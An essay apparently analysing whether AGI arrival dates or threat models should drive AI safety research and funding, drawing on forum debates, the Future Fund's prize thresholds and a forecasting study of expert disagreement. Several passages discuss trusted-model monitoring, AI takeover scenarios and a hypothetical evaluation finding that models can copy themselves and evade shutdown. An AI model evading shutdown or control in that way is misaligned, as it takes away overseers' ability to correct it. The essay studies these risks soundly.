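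Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought the time for theory might end long before the last 18 months. Scientists had understood the basic principles of aerodynamics for decades by the time the Wright brothers were testing early designs. If AGI is less than ten years away, the commenter reasoned, most of the theory behind it probably exists already, and starting a research career that will produce nothing for five years is probably unwise. A safety idea that requires a different kind of AI could then come too late, even if engineers could implement it in six months.

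Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people can hand incomplete research agendas to AI systems once those systems are capable enough to continue them. Human research done now would give the AIs more directions to choose from. This makes slow theoretical research worth more to someone with short timelines, but only if the AIs do the research honestly and there is enough time to use the results. A very fast takeoff could leave too little time.

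### How sharp is the five-year limit?

A simple calculation shows that the value of training people changes gradually. Suppose a student needs five years of study and then works until AI arrives, while an experienced researcher works the whole time. Ignoring retirement, the student has to be this much more productive to achieve the same total:

| Years until AI arrives | Years the student works | How productive the student must be |
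|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 times |
| 10 | 5 | 2 times |
| 30 | 25 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 95 | 1.05 times |

Whether timelines are 30 or 100 years makes too little difference to affect most decisions, as Wentworth says. Whether they are 10 or 30 years could still decide who gets hired, because many promising students would be 1.5 times as productive as the alternative, but few would be twice as productive. If timelines are shorter than ten years, each year matters a great deal.

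Movement building has no clear time limit. An organisation that grows as slowly as Giving What We Can did may need well over ten years, so its founders would want to know whether AI is 10 or 30 years away.

### When forecasts fall inside the limits

Wentworth relied on the fact that in 2022, as he told a commenter, most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff would not happen within 18 months. Forecasters are much less confident now. The late-2026 Metaculus forecast for a general AI system gives a 25% chance of arrival before March 2028 and more than a 50% chance within five years. Even Ord's later forecast gives about a 20% chance within five years. Takeoff might begin some time after these milestones, but nobody who accepts these forecasts can assume it will begin beyond both limits.

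*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* made this objection in 2022. It mostly accepted Wentworth's premises but gave a 5% chance that within five years an AI would start improving itself without much extra computing power and become uncontrollable within a month or two. It therefore placed a lower value on mentoring and slow research. A 5% chance alone justifies only a small reduction, because a five-year project would still have a 95% chance of finishing in time, but the argument is much stronger at today's higher probabilities.

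Suppose a team can either implement the best current idea, which helps only if takeoff comes within 18 months, or search for a better one, which helps only if takeoff comes later. If both options would do equal good when they help, and the chance of takeoff within 18 months is 2%, searching is worth 49 times as much as implementing. If the chance is 25%, searching is worth only three times as much. tlevin's multiplier of three for early scenarios would then make the two options equally good, and the field would have reason to do both.

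Wentworth's argument therefore still helps identify which disagreements about dates matter. In his framework, it matters little whether the median is 2038 or 2050, but a lot whether the chance of takeoff by early 2028 is 2% or 25%. Two people with the same median can disagree about that chance.

Even then, a team shouldn't start implementation just because it has reached a start date based on an old forecast. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of someone who predicted AGI in five years and, three and a half years later, begins the final 18 months of preparation. The team would do better to check whether the developments behind the forecast have happened. Those developments might also indicate what kind of AI to prepare for.

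### Does the date change the design, or the design the date?

Daniel Paleka, a commenter, made the main objection to Wentworth. He thought that whether AI arrives within 10 years or in 10 to 30 is strongly correlated with whether the first dangerous models will resemble current ones. This matters for interpretability because methods that work on transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, might fail completely on another design. He thought that, of Anthropic's 2022 interpretability results, only the ideas about how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons might carry over.

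Wentworth accepted that the design of the first dangerous AI is correlated with the date it arrives. He called the design "highly relevant" and thought that evidence about it was the main benefit of research on timelines. But he said that the design affects the date, not the other way round, so most people who forecast dates would do better to study the design directly.

This is a case of a common cause. If present methods are good enough to produce dangerous AI, it will probably arrive soon and look familiar. If they aren't, it will probably arrive later and look different. In a diagram, both arrows start from the same place:

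**arrival date ← how far present methods can go → design of the first dangerous AI**

Learning that AI will arrive early is evidence that it will resemble today's systems, even if the date doesn't cause the resemblance. Similarly, a falling barometer needle is good evidence of rain because low air pressure makes the needle fall and often brings rain, but moving the needle by hand won't change the weather.

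An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this evidence might be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that present methods are good enough. If they are, AI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, and if they aren't, it has a 20% chance. Someone who learned that AI would arrive within ten years should raise their probability that present methods are good enough to 86% (0.48 ÷ 0.56). Someone who learned that it would arrive later should lower it to 27% (0.12 ÷ 0.44). Interpretability research that works only on present systems would be about three times as likely to be relevant if AI arrived within ten years as if it arrived later.

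The expected arrival date of dangerous AI is useful evidence about its design only because nobody knows the design yet. The reason for a new forecast also matters. A discovery that transformers can learn much more efficiently should make a researcher more confident that dangerous AI will be a transformer. A breakthrough in a rival design could bring the expected date forward by just as much, but it should make the researcher less confident of that and lead them to favor different research.

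Studying the design directly also has the drawback of revealing more than a forecast that gives only a date. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warned that evidence about which design will succeed first is just what AI companies need to build it.

### A halt in chip production

Adam Jermyn, another commenter, described a case in which the date seems to come first. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, he would expect AGI much later, even though he had learned nothing about which design works best. Researchers would then have time to discover more efficient designs that nobody can build today, and one of those might produce AGI before present methods did.

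AGI arrives when the first workable design is ready, so delaying one design can change both when AGI arrives and which design it uses. Suppose present methods would produce AGI in 2032 and an undiscovered alternative would do so in 2045. AGI would then arrive in 2032 through present methods. If a chip shortage delayed present methods until 2055 but didn't affect the alternative, AGI would arrive in 2045 with the alternative design.

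Wentworth had already said he would probably accept a narrower version of this argument, in which the time until present methods succeed helps determine which design comes first. Jermyn endorsed that version but thought the point was broader, because some information about timelines has nothing to do with which design is ahead. The arrival date in this example is still a result of the race between designs, so Wentworth's diagram needs an extra cause more than a reversed arrow.

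The extra cause matters most to people who want to delay AI. A policy that restricted computing power but not work on algorithms would act like Jermyn's chip shortage. If it delayed AI by ten years, researchers might have to make a less familiar kind of AI safe, and today's interpretability tools would be less likely to work on it. Supporters of such a policy therefore can't treat the date AI arrives as just a sign of something else.

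AGI that arrives early may not have a familiar design either. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* considered mainstream methods unlikely to produce sudden, uncontrolled self-improvement. Its author worried more about AI modelled on the human brain and about small groups trying unusual algorithms, which could succeed at any time. A safety researcher commenting on Brundage's 2022 post about timelines, discussed below, thought such surprises were less likely. The commenter gave at most a 15% chance that AGI would ever come from something like a sudden insight, and expected any such insight to need at least three to five years of further work.

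### Takeoff, rivals and training methods

Timelines are also evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Forethought describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress, which are improving software, improving chip designs, and expanding chip production. The faster processes will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is more likely to depend on software and a late one on factories, which take longer to build. Also, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, advanced AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

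A slow takeoff makes it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. If capabilities jump too far between models, the weaker model may be unable to interpret the stronger one's behavior. A person who moves their date for AGI from 2045 to 2028 may therefore lose confidence in monitoring. But the speed of progress can also determine the date. In the *Timelines ARE relevant* scenarios, AGI is about 15 years away if AI helps only modestly with AI research, but might be five years away if that help starts to accelerate progress soon.

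Timelines directly affect who builds AI, because a long wait gives China, new companies and government projects a chance to overtake today's leaders. Forethought notes that many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, so their ideas have a good chance of being used. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still over a Chinese one. Building a strong AI safety community in China is more valuable if AI arrives late, both because the work is slow and because China is more likely to be in the lead. Contacts at American AI companies are less useful in that case.

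Training methods may change too. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing before teaching them to behave in particular ways. Forethought suggests that this gives the models a good understanding of human values, which makes it easier to teach them to act on those values. This might be much harder with an AI that had learned from the start by trying to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Early AI may be safer in this respect because it is more likely to come from present methods.

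The benefits of human text work against most of the other links between timelines and danger. Forethought still expects takeover to be less likely if AI arrives late, because people will have done more safety research and takeoff will probably be slower. Someone who gives more weight to the benefits of human text could conclude that a late arrival makes takeover more likely. A planner therefore can't tell from a timeline alone whether the danger is higher or lower.

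These links are all indirect, but the date would affect priorities even if everyone knew the answers to the other questions. Suppose two researchers both know that the first dangerous AI will be a transformer, built by an American company and followed by a slow takeoff. If one has three years and the other has thirteen, only the second can finish a ten-year project. The safety researcher who commented on Brundage's post distinguished the direct and indirect effects of timelines on their own plans. With a five-year deadline, they would scale up the best existing methods despite their flaws. With ten years, they would look for new concepts, and with twenty they would do more to train people and define the problems. The indirect effect was that a longer timeline would make them more interested in theory that applies to many kinds of AI. They guessed that between a quarter and a half of AI safety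 researchers would find better timeline forecasts similarly useful.

### Do policymakers need better dates?

*Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Brundage, 2022) made a similar argument about policy seven weeks before Wentworth's post. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI but was giving his own views, accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. But he thought that most of the right actions were the same across the range under serious debate. Companies, for example, needed better ways to assess risks and to coordinate with one another on safety. Governments needed capable staff and serious regulation, and both needed more research.

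Brundage supported this with his own experience. He and his colleagues had been very confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, and they were right, but knowing this in advance had not helped them that much in preparing. People still had to examine each system when it appeared, and he thought some of the risks were impossible to foresee.

One commenter replied that broad goals may not depend on dates, but specific actions often do. About once a week, in conversations about careers or building the AI safety community, the commenter ended up saying that it all depended on AI timelines. If AI is coming soon, recruiters should look for very promising technical researchers. If timelines are moderate, they should put relatively more effort into policy, where careers take longer to produce results. If AI is far away, they can spend more time on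 broad ideas about humanity's long-term future.

Both can be right. "Get capable people into government" is good advice whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2045, but the date affects whether a recruiter should choose a former senior official or a 19-year-old student. Forethought similarly notes that supporting a candidate for junior office makes more sense if the candidate has time to reach a more powerful office before AI arrives.

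*AGI Timelines in Governance* rejected Brundage's claim more directly, arguing in December 2022 that a difference of more than a couple of years can change which actions are best. The post estimates the probability that each strategy is more promising on one timeline than on another, giving 80% for its advice on outreach to highly motivated young people and senior researchers, but only 60% for its advice to avoid publicising the risk from AGI. These are guesses, and 60% is not much better than even odds.

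Carl Shulman, another commenter on Brundage's post, pointed to large spending decisions as a case where timelines matter. If the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles, the chance that a result will be used in that period also doubles, so a funder can justify paying twice as much for it. A policy campaign worth $50 million to a funder who puts the chance of AGI in that period at 10% would be worth $100 million at 20%. If the campaign costs $80 million, it is worth funding at 20% but not at 10%. Shulman had in mind AI companies, chip production and American politics, which could absorb billions of dollars a year.

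Brundage agreed that spending on this scale might depend more on timelines, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. Wentworth was less convinced by one version of the idea, buying up chips or chip companies, because chipmakers would raise their prices within months and their output within about two years, and new companies would enter the market in roughly five. The purchase would be worth considering only if AGI were about five years away or less. When most forecasts were longer than that, this was an argument for ignoring timelines, but once forecasts are that short, it becomes a reason to take them into account.

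People can agree that forecasting dates is overrated and still disagree about what to do. One commenter thought timeline research was even less useful than Brundage did, yet rejected several of the actions he had presented as robust. The commenter believed that nobody was close to knowing how to align AI, that new regulation could easily backfire, and that most attempts to place well-meaning people at AI companies had probably done harm. Brundage replied that he should have distinguished actions he considered good on any timeline from actions every reasonable person would support. The two disagreed about how hard alignment is and which institutions can help, and a better forecast would not have settled either question.

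Timelines once shaped the debate over whether policy should address advanced AI at all. According to *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, people with long timelines used to argue for ignoring advanced AI and concentrating on existing problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's post, guessed that people discussed timelines so much because many outsiders' decision whether to work on AI safety depends on the date, and these outsiders far outnumber the researchers choosing between alignment projects.

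### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people in the field should spend much less time on timelines. They favour projects that make sense on almost any timeline, and consider a pause a good example because they would demand the same thing if progress were faster than expected. They argue that a plan that changes whenever a company releases a new model was probably too fragile to begin with.

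They also object to abandoning a project because its best year may come too late. Suppose a campaign would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029. Its organiser could instead spend half of 2027 looking for a faster project, then do 2 units of good a year. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, both choices will have produced 3 units. If it arrives a year later, the original campaign will have produced 7 and the replacement only 5. On these figures, switching never puts the organiser ahead, however early AI arrives. Switching would be better only if the new project did more good each year or took less time to find.

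But even a campaign for a pause depends partly on dates. If the important decisions come before January 2029, the current US administration will make most of the American ones, and campaigners need people whom Republicans will listen to. If they come later, contacts in both parties are worth having. Campaigners also have to decide how quickly to spend their money, and judge whether officials will still remember today's arguments when they have to choose. For this they need only rough probabilities for the next few years and for the years after that, which is also how tlevin analyses the timing of decisions.

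Robust plans can leave out work that helps only in the long run. Some alignment researchers think AGI still requires several fundamental ideas and may take many decades, and they want more projects that would pay off in 20 to 50 years. They accept that AGI might come sooner, but they expect nobody would have solved alignment by then, so work on those early scenarios would achieve little. People who can't contribute within five years could still do work that would be useful later.

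These researchers also worry about what happens when funders share a forecast, even a correct one. Suppose ten funders all think there is a 70% chance of AGI within ten years, and each pays for the best project on its own list. If they don't check what the others are funding, all ten may choose fast projects, leaving slow ones unfunded despite the 30% chance that AGI takes longer. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders, seeing few good proposals, conclude they aren't missing much.

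One slow project they recommend is research on increasing human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for people today but more intelligent people could solve it, having those people a year earlier would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Long timelines make this project possible, but the reason to choose it is the belief that alignment is extremely hard. Someone with the same timelines who expected current methods to work would have little reason to prioritize it.

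## What do funders' thresholds and studies of disagreement show?

In September 2022, the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced how far its forecasts about AI would have to move before it seriously changed its approach. It offered up to $1.5 million for published work that moved them that far. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

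### The Future Fund's thresholds

The fund asked about the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and about two possible dates for AGI. It would count AGI as developed once AI had transformed the world as much as if programs could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. A catastrophe meant that humanity died out or lost most of its future potential because people lost control of AGI. The shifts in the table are calculated from the fund's figures.

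| | Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | AGI by January 2043 | AGI by January 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's estimate | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Lower threshold | 7% | 10% | 30% |
| Upper threshold | 35% | 45% | none |
| Upper threshold ÷ estimate | 2.33 | 2.25 | – |
| Upward shift in log-odds | 1.12 | 1.19 | – |
| Downward shift in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| Prize for reaching a threshold | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
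| Prize for moving the estimate below 3% or above 75% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | none |

Log-odds are a fairer way to compare changes in probability than ratios, because a probability can't rise above 100%. If an event has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, the thresholds for catastrophe and for AGI by 2043 are almost equally far from the fund's estimates. The prizes are also the same, so the fund gave the date of AGI and the likelihood of catastrophe about equal weight.

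Multiplying the probabilities gives much the same result. If the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives before 2043, the chance of AGI by then followed by a catastrophe is 3% (0.20 × 0.15). Raising the chance of catastrophe given AGI to its upper threshold increases this to 7%, while raising the chance of AGI by 2043 to its upper threshold increases it to 6.75%. Reducing them one at a time to their lower thresholds gives 1.4% and 1.5%, respectively.

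The two changes would still call for different grants. Suppose the fund halved its estimate for AGI by 2043 but still gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100. If the 15% likelihood of catastrophe given AGI applied to the whole century, the total risk would stay at 9%, and the fund would mainly have more time to deal with it. If that likelihood fell to 7% instead, the total risk would drop to 4.2%, and the fund would have reason to spend less on the problem.

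The thresholds are also an imperfect measure of what mattered to the fund. They were round numbers, and the estimates were Beckstead's own, which he described as fair betting odds rather than the output of a detailed model. Besides their greater potential value, his reasons for rewarding only large changes were that they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. These last two reasons could hold even if a change in the date affected fewer grants than an equally large change in the likelihood.

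The fund set no threshold for changing its mind about how AI might cause harm. Its announcement named two dangers, loss of control to AI systems and the concentration of power in the hands of people with advanced AI, but gave a probability only for loss of control. Yet the fund worried that it might be mistaken and should be working on "entirely different aspects of the problem". Someone who convinced the fund that a human coup was the greater danger would have won neither of the largest prizes, unless the argument also moved one of the listed forecasts. They could still have competed for one of three $50,000 prizes for the work that most improved the fund's overall view.

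Because of this omission, the equal weighting applies only to the date and to the likelihood of one kind of harm. The fund may still have considered the route important. A contest needs questions with clear answers, and it is easier to state a threshold for a date than for the relative importance of several dangers.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the contest's December deadline. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Nobody learned whether crossing a threshold would have redirected any money. The late-2026 Metaculus forecast is well above the fund's upper threshold for AGI by 2043, though Metaculus uses a less demanding definition than the fund did.

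### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2022), the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced a replacement contest so that contestants' work would not go to waste. It described the "timing, pathways, and implications" of future AI as uncertain, which covers the route to harm as well as the date. The new contest opened in 2023 with a smaller prize pool, different judges and new criteria for winning.

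Open Philanthropy said the contest's purpose was unchanged and expected contestants to adapt their Future Fund entries easily. That suggests the contest stayed close to the earlier questions about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe. Such a contest shows what a funder is unsure about, but readers can't tell which answer would change the grants unless the funder says what it would do differently.

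### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

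The institute had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers attributed this to a lack of serious discussion, or thought the experts were not the right people to make the case for AI risk.

For the new study, the institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism recommended most of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The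 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups still disagreed under a less extreme definition. For an event in which AI killed more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

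Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics said extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group said survival would require a long series of things to go right, and thought past events were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

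### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that would either happen or not by 2030. The institute chose 33 and asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each, and about an hour on four others. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

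Their "value of information" score measures how much uncertainty about the catastrophe a person expects to lose by learning whether the event happened. The examples in Rosenberg and colleagues' report fit this standard formula, with logarithms to base 10:

Value = H(u) − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)]

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here u is the current estimate of the probability of catastrophe, c is the probability of the event, and u₁ and u₀ are the estimates if the event does or doesn't happen. H is zero when someone is certain and highest when they think the chance is 50%.

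Someone might give a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would raise the 20% to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Their uncertainty would fall from 0.217 to an average of 0.213. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum, which is a high score by the study's standards.

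A related score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people expect their estimates to be once they know the answer. One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The report works through this question for a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael:

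| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Combining their odds gives about 22%. The expected gap is about 21.7 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2), one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and applied the resulting 5.35% reduction to the original gap. On either measure, resolving one of the best cruxes in the study would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement on average.

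Even that small gain depends on testers not finding these abilities in AI. If they did find them, Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more, so the two would disagree more.

A low score was partly unavoidable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Whatever people learn before 2030, a catastrophe could still occur in the seven decades that follow. The study also scored each question separately, so it doesn't show how far several surprises together would have moved the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle such a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

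### Is it faster progress or dangerous behaviour that changes minds?

The scores for individual questions give some indication of which kind of news matters more. The table shows the median value of information as a share of each person's maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
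| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| A robot can assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions | 0.46% | 0% |
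| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

The last three events, including the Ferrari test that Metaculus also uses, would be signs of fast progress, but the median participant would learn little or nothing about the danger from them. Evidence about what AI might do to people, or whether anyone could align it, generally scored higher.

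This doesn't cleanly separate beliefs about when AI will arrive from beliefs about how dangerous it will be. An alignment researcher could halve their estimate because they expected AI later or because they had found a way to make it safe. The METR question is also ambiguous. One concerned participant would have added ten percentage points to their estimate because such a finding implied shorter timelines. Others would have become less worried, reasoning that the tests had caught the problem in time.

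Some questions about speed also did better on the other score, value of discrimination, which measures how well a question would bring the groups together. The question with the second-highest median was whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone thought that would be a bad sign, since it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself. With only 22 participants, many of the differences in rank could be due to chance.

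A longer-term question comes closer to testing the effect of an early arrival. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, a transformation on the scale AI forecasters usually have in mind. The median concerned participant thought it 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%. For the concerned group, the question's value of information was 8.93% of the maximum, higher than that of any question about 2030.

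But even if the groups had agreed that such growth would occur, they would still have disagreed widely about the danger. If it happened, the median estimate of catastrophe would be 26% for the concerned group and 0.5% for the sceptics, a fiftyfold difference. The METR finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate more, from 0.1% to 1%.

Participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply about the risk of catastrophe. Ten would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some reasoned that AI able to transform the economy could also do great harm. Others thought that people could get so much useful work out of AI only if they had learned to control it. What a forecast of transformative growth implies for safety work therefore depends on whether such growth would be evidence that people can control AI.

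### The same century, but different dates for danger

The groups gave similar probabilities that powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, would arrive by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. Their timelines could still differ greatly, because one person who expects such AI by 2100 might expect it in 2030 and another in 2090.

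The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world, because some important tasks would still need people and because robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, for example because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back. The concerned group gave that outcome a 4% chance.

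The 405-year gap therefore reflects different expectations about how quickly technology will improve, how societies will use AI, and whether they will keep control of it. The question was also hard to interpret, since some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary asked whether displacement would include a future in which people followed the advice of AIs that truly represented their interests.

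The groups were closer on the total danger over a thousand years. The researchers asked about AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

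These are separate medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Much of the dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century is thus about when the serious harm will come, which is a different question from when powerful AI will arrive.

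### Different dangers in first place

The disagreement over extinction by 2100 was much wider for some routes than for others:

| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The concerned group considered deliberate extermination by AI 24 times as likely as extinction through human misuse, while the sceptics considered misuse slightly more likely. Given a fixed budget for preventing extinction from AI and equally effective projects, the concerned group would start with misaligned AI and the sceptics with misuse. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a milder harm, a large fall in human wellbeing caused by misuse.

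The difference came mainly from disagreement about what goals advanced AI would have. Sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and that few would require killing everyone. They added that violence and deception take effort and resources, and that an AI trained on human writing might absorb human values. The concerned participants replied that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so an AI could have reason to remove people without hating them. They also thought that even if most developers set safe limits, somebody would eventually build an AI without such limits.

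Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant area, how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how difficult it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The first concerns timelines, and the other three concern threat models. The researchers didn't estimate how much of the disagreement each source explains, so beliefs about timelines could matter more than the other three combined.

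The researchers also treated each side mostly as one group, even though people on the same side disagreed about which dangers were most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute says later work could examine how these different scenarios influence people's forecasts.

### What changed people's minds during the study

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe over the eight weeks, and none raised them. Three did so because governments and the public were responding more to the risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and one of the three, who went from 60% to 30%, was encouraged by how seriously leading figures were taking the risk. A fourth had reconsidered how often species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, so they may not have thought AI was less dangerous overall. The sixth gave no reason.

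None of the five explanations was a later arrival date. This is slight evidence that real changes of mind come more from threat-model beliefs, particularly beliefs about how society will respond, than from timelines. But two months is a short time, and AI was advancing unusually fast in public during the study, so people had little reason to expect a later arrival.

These changes also cast doubt on people's predictions of what would change their minds. Concerned participants had often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered those estimates because policymakers were paying attention. Answers depended on how long people thought about a question. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI killed people in two increasingly deadly events, their median estimate of catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. When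 they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such disaster.

The Future Fund's thresholds have the same weakness, since they were also predictions by people about their own reactions.

### From beliefs to choices of work

The collaboration measured participants' beliefs about risk, not their choices of work. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One considered 1% a high risk. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, so the size of the risk within this range is not an action crux for that participant.

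So neither the Future Fund's contest nor the collaboration tests whether timelines or threat models do more to set priorities. A direct test would record when people expect transformative AI, which routes to harm worry them most, and what those same people work on or fund. Even a strong association would not show that people's views determined their work, because a person may adopt the threat model common among their colleagues after taking a job.

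Researchers could address part of that problem with an experiment that randomly assigns participants to plan for AI in 2030 or 2040, and for either scheming or a human coup as the main danger. They could then compare how much each change altered the projects people chose. The result would still depend on which dates and dangers the researchers picked, so they would need to test changes in belief that are about equally common in real life. The experiment would also show only what people say they would do. Following the same people for several years would show whether their work changed when their beliefs did.

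## Where have changed timelines reordered agendas?

Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the AI testing nonprofit METR, has published a short timeline, advice based on it and a later correction to the date. Readers can compare his forecasts directly with his recommendations. Organisations seldom make this comparison so easy, because they tend to revise several beliefs at once and explain the result afterwards.

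### Jurkovic's dates and his advice

In December 2024, Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI was the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In his scenario, AI agents would competently handle coding tasks lasting several days by the end of 2026, and the US government would then take close control of the leading companies. From 2027, AI agents would do most of the work inside those companies, and by the end of 2028 people would no longer be able to contribute to the technical research.

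Most of the advice was his own, but he also drew on the ideas of about 50 participants in workshops he had run on the subject. He called his recommendations "robustly good actions". He wanted people to join the few organisations with influence over the outcome, and to become the experts whom officials and company leaders would call first. He also advised them to plan each year separately and skip intermediate steps. For example, someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning firm to qualify for a job at a leading AI company should consider applying to the AI company at once. He advised researchers elsewhere to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that anyone inside such a company would use it.

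Jurkovic accepted that some projects are bets on long timelines, but he wanted people to value them less than they would if AGI were 20 years away. One reader asked whether anybody could still affect the outcome if AGI was so close. Jurkovic granted that short timelines might make the problem harder to influence, but like Delaney, he thought the problem's neglect made each newcomer more valuable.

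His timeline then lengthened. A reply in the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, apparently his, puts the median in the second half of 2028. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029. He explained that his predictions for 2025 had been a little too bullish, and that AI had done less than he expected to speed up its own development and spread through the economy. He no longer endorsed the original timeline but still endorsed the recommendations.

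This is weak evidence that the date made no difference, because the time left had grown by less than a year even though the date had moved by two. The end of 2027 was three years away when he wrote the advice, and the end of 2029 was just under four years away when he corrected it, so anyone choosing a project had almost the same amount of time on both days. Some of the advice would also suit a longer wait. He said, for example, that protecting one's health calls for similar habits over three years or ten. But he told readers who had planned for 10 or 20 years that they should probably change or speed up their plans, so he did think a large enough change in the date mattered.

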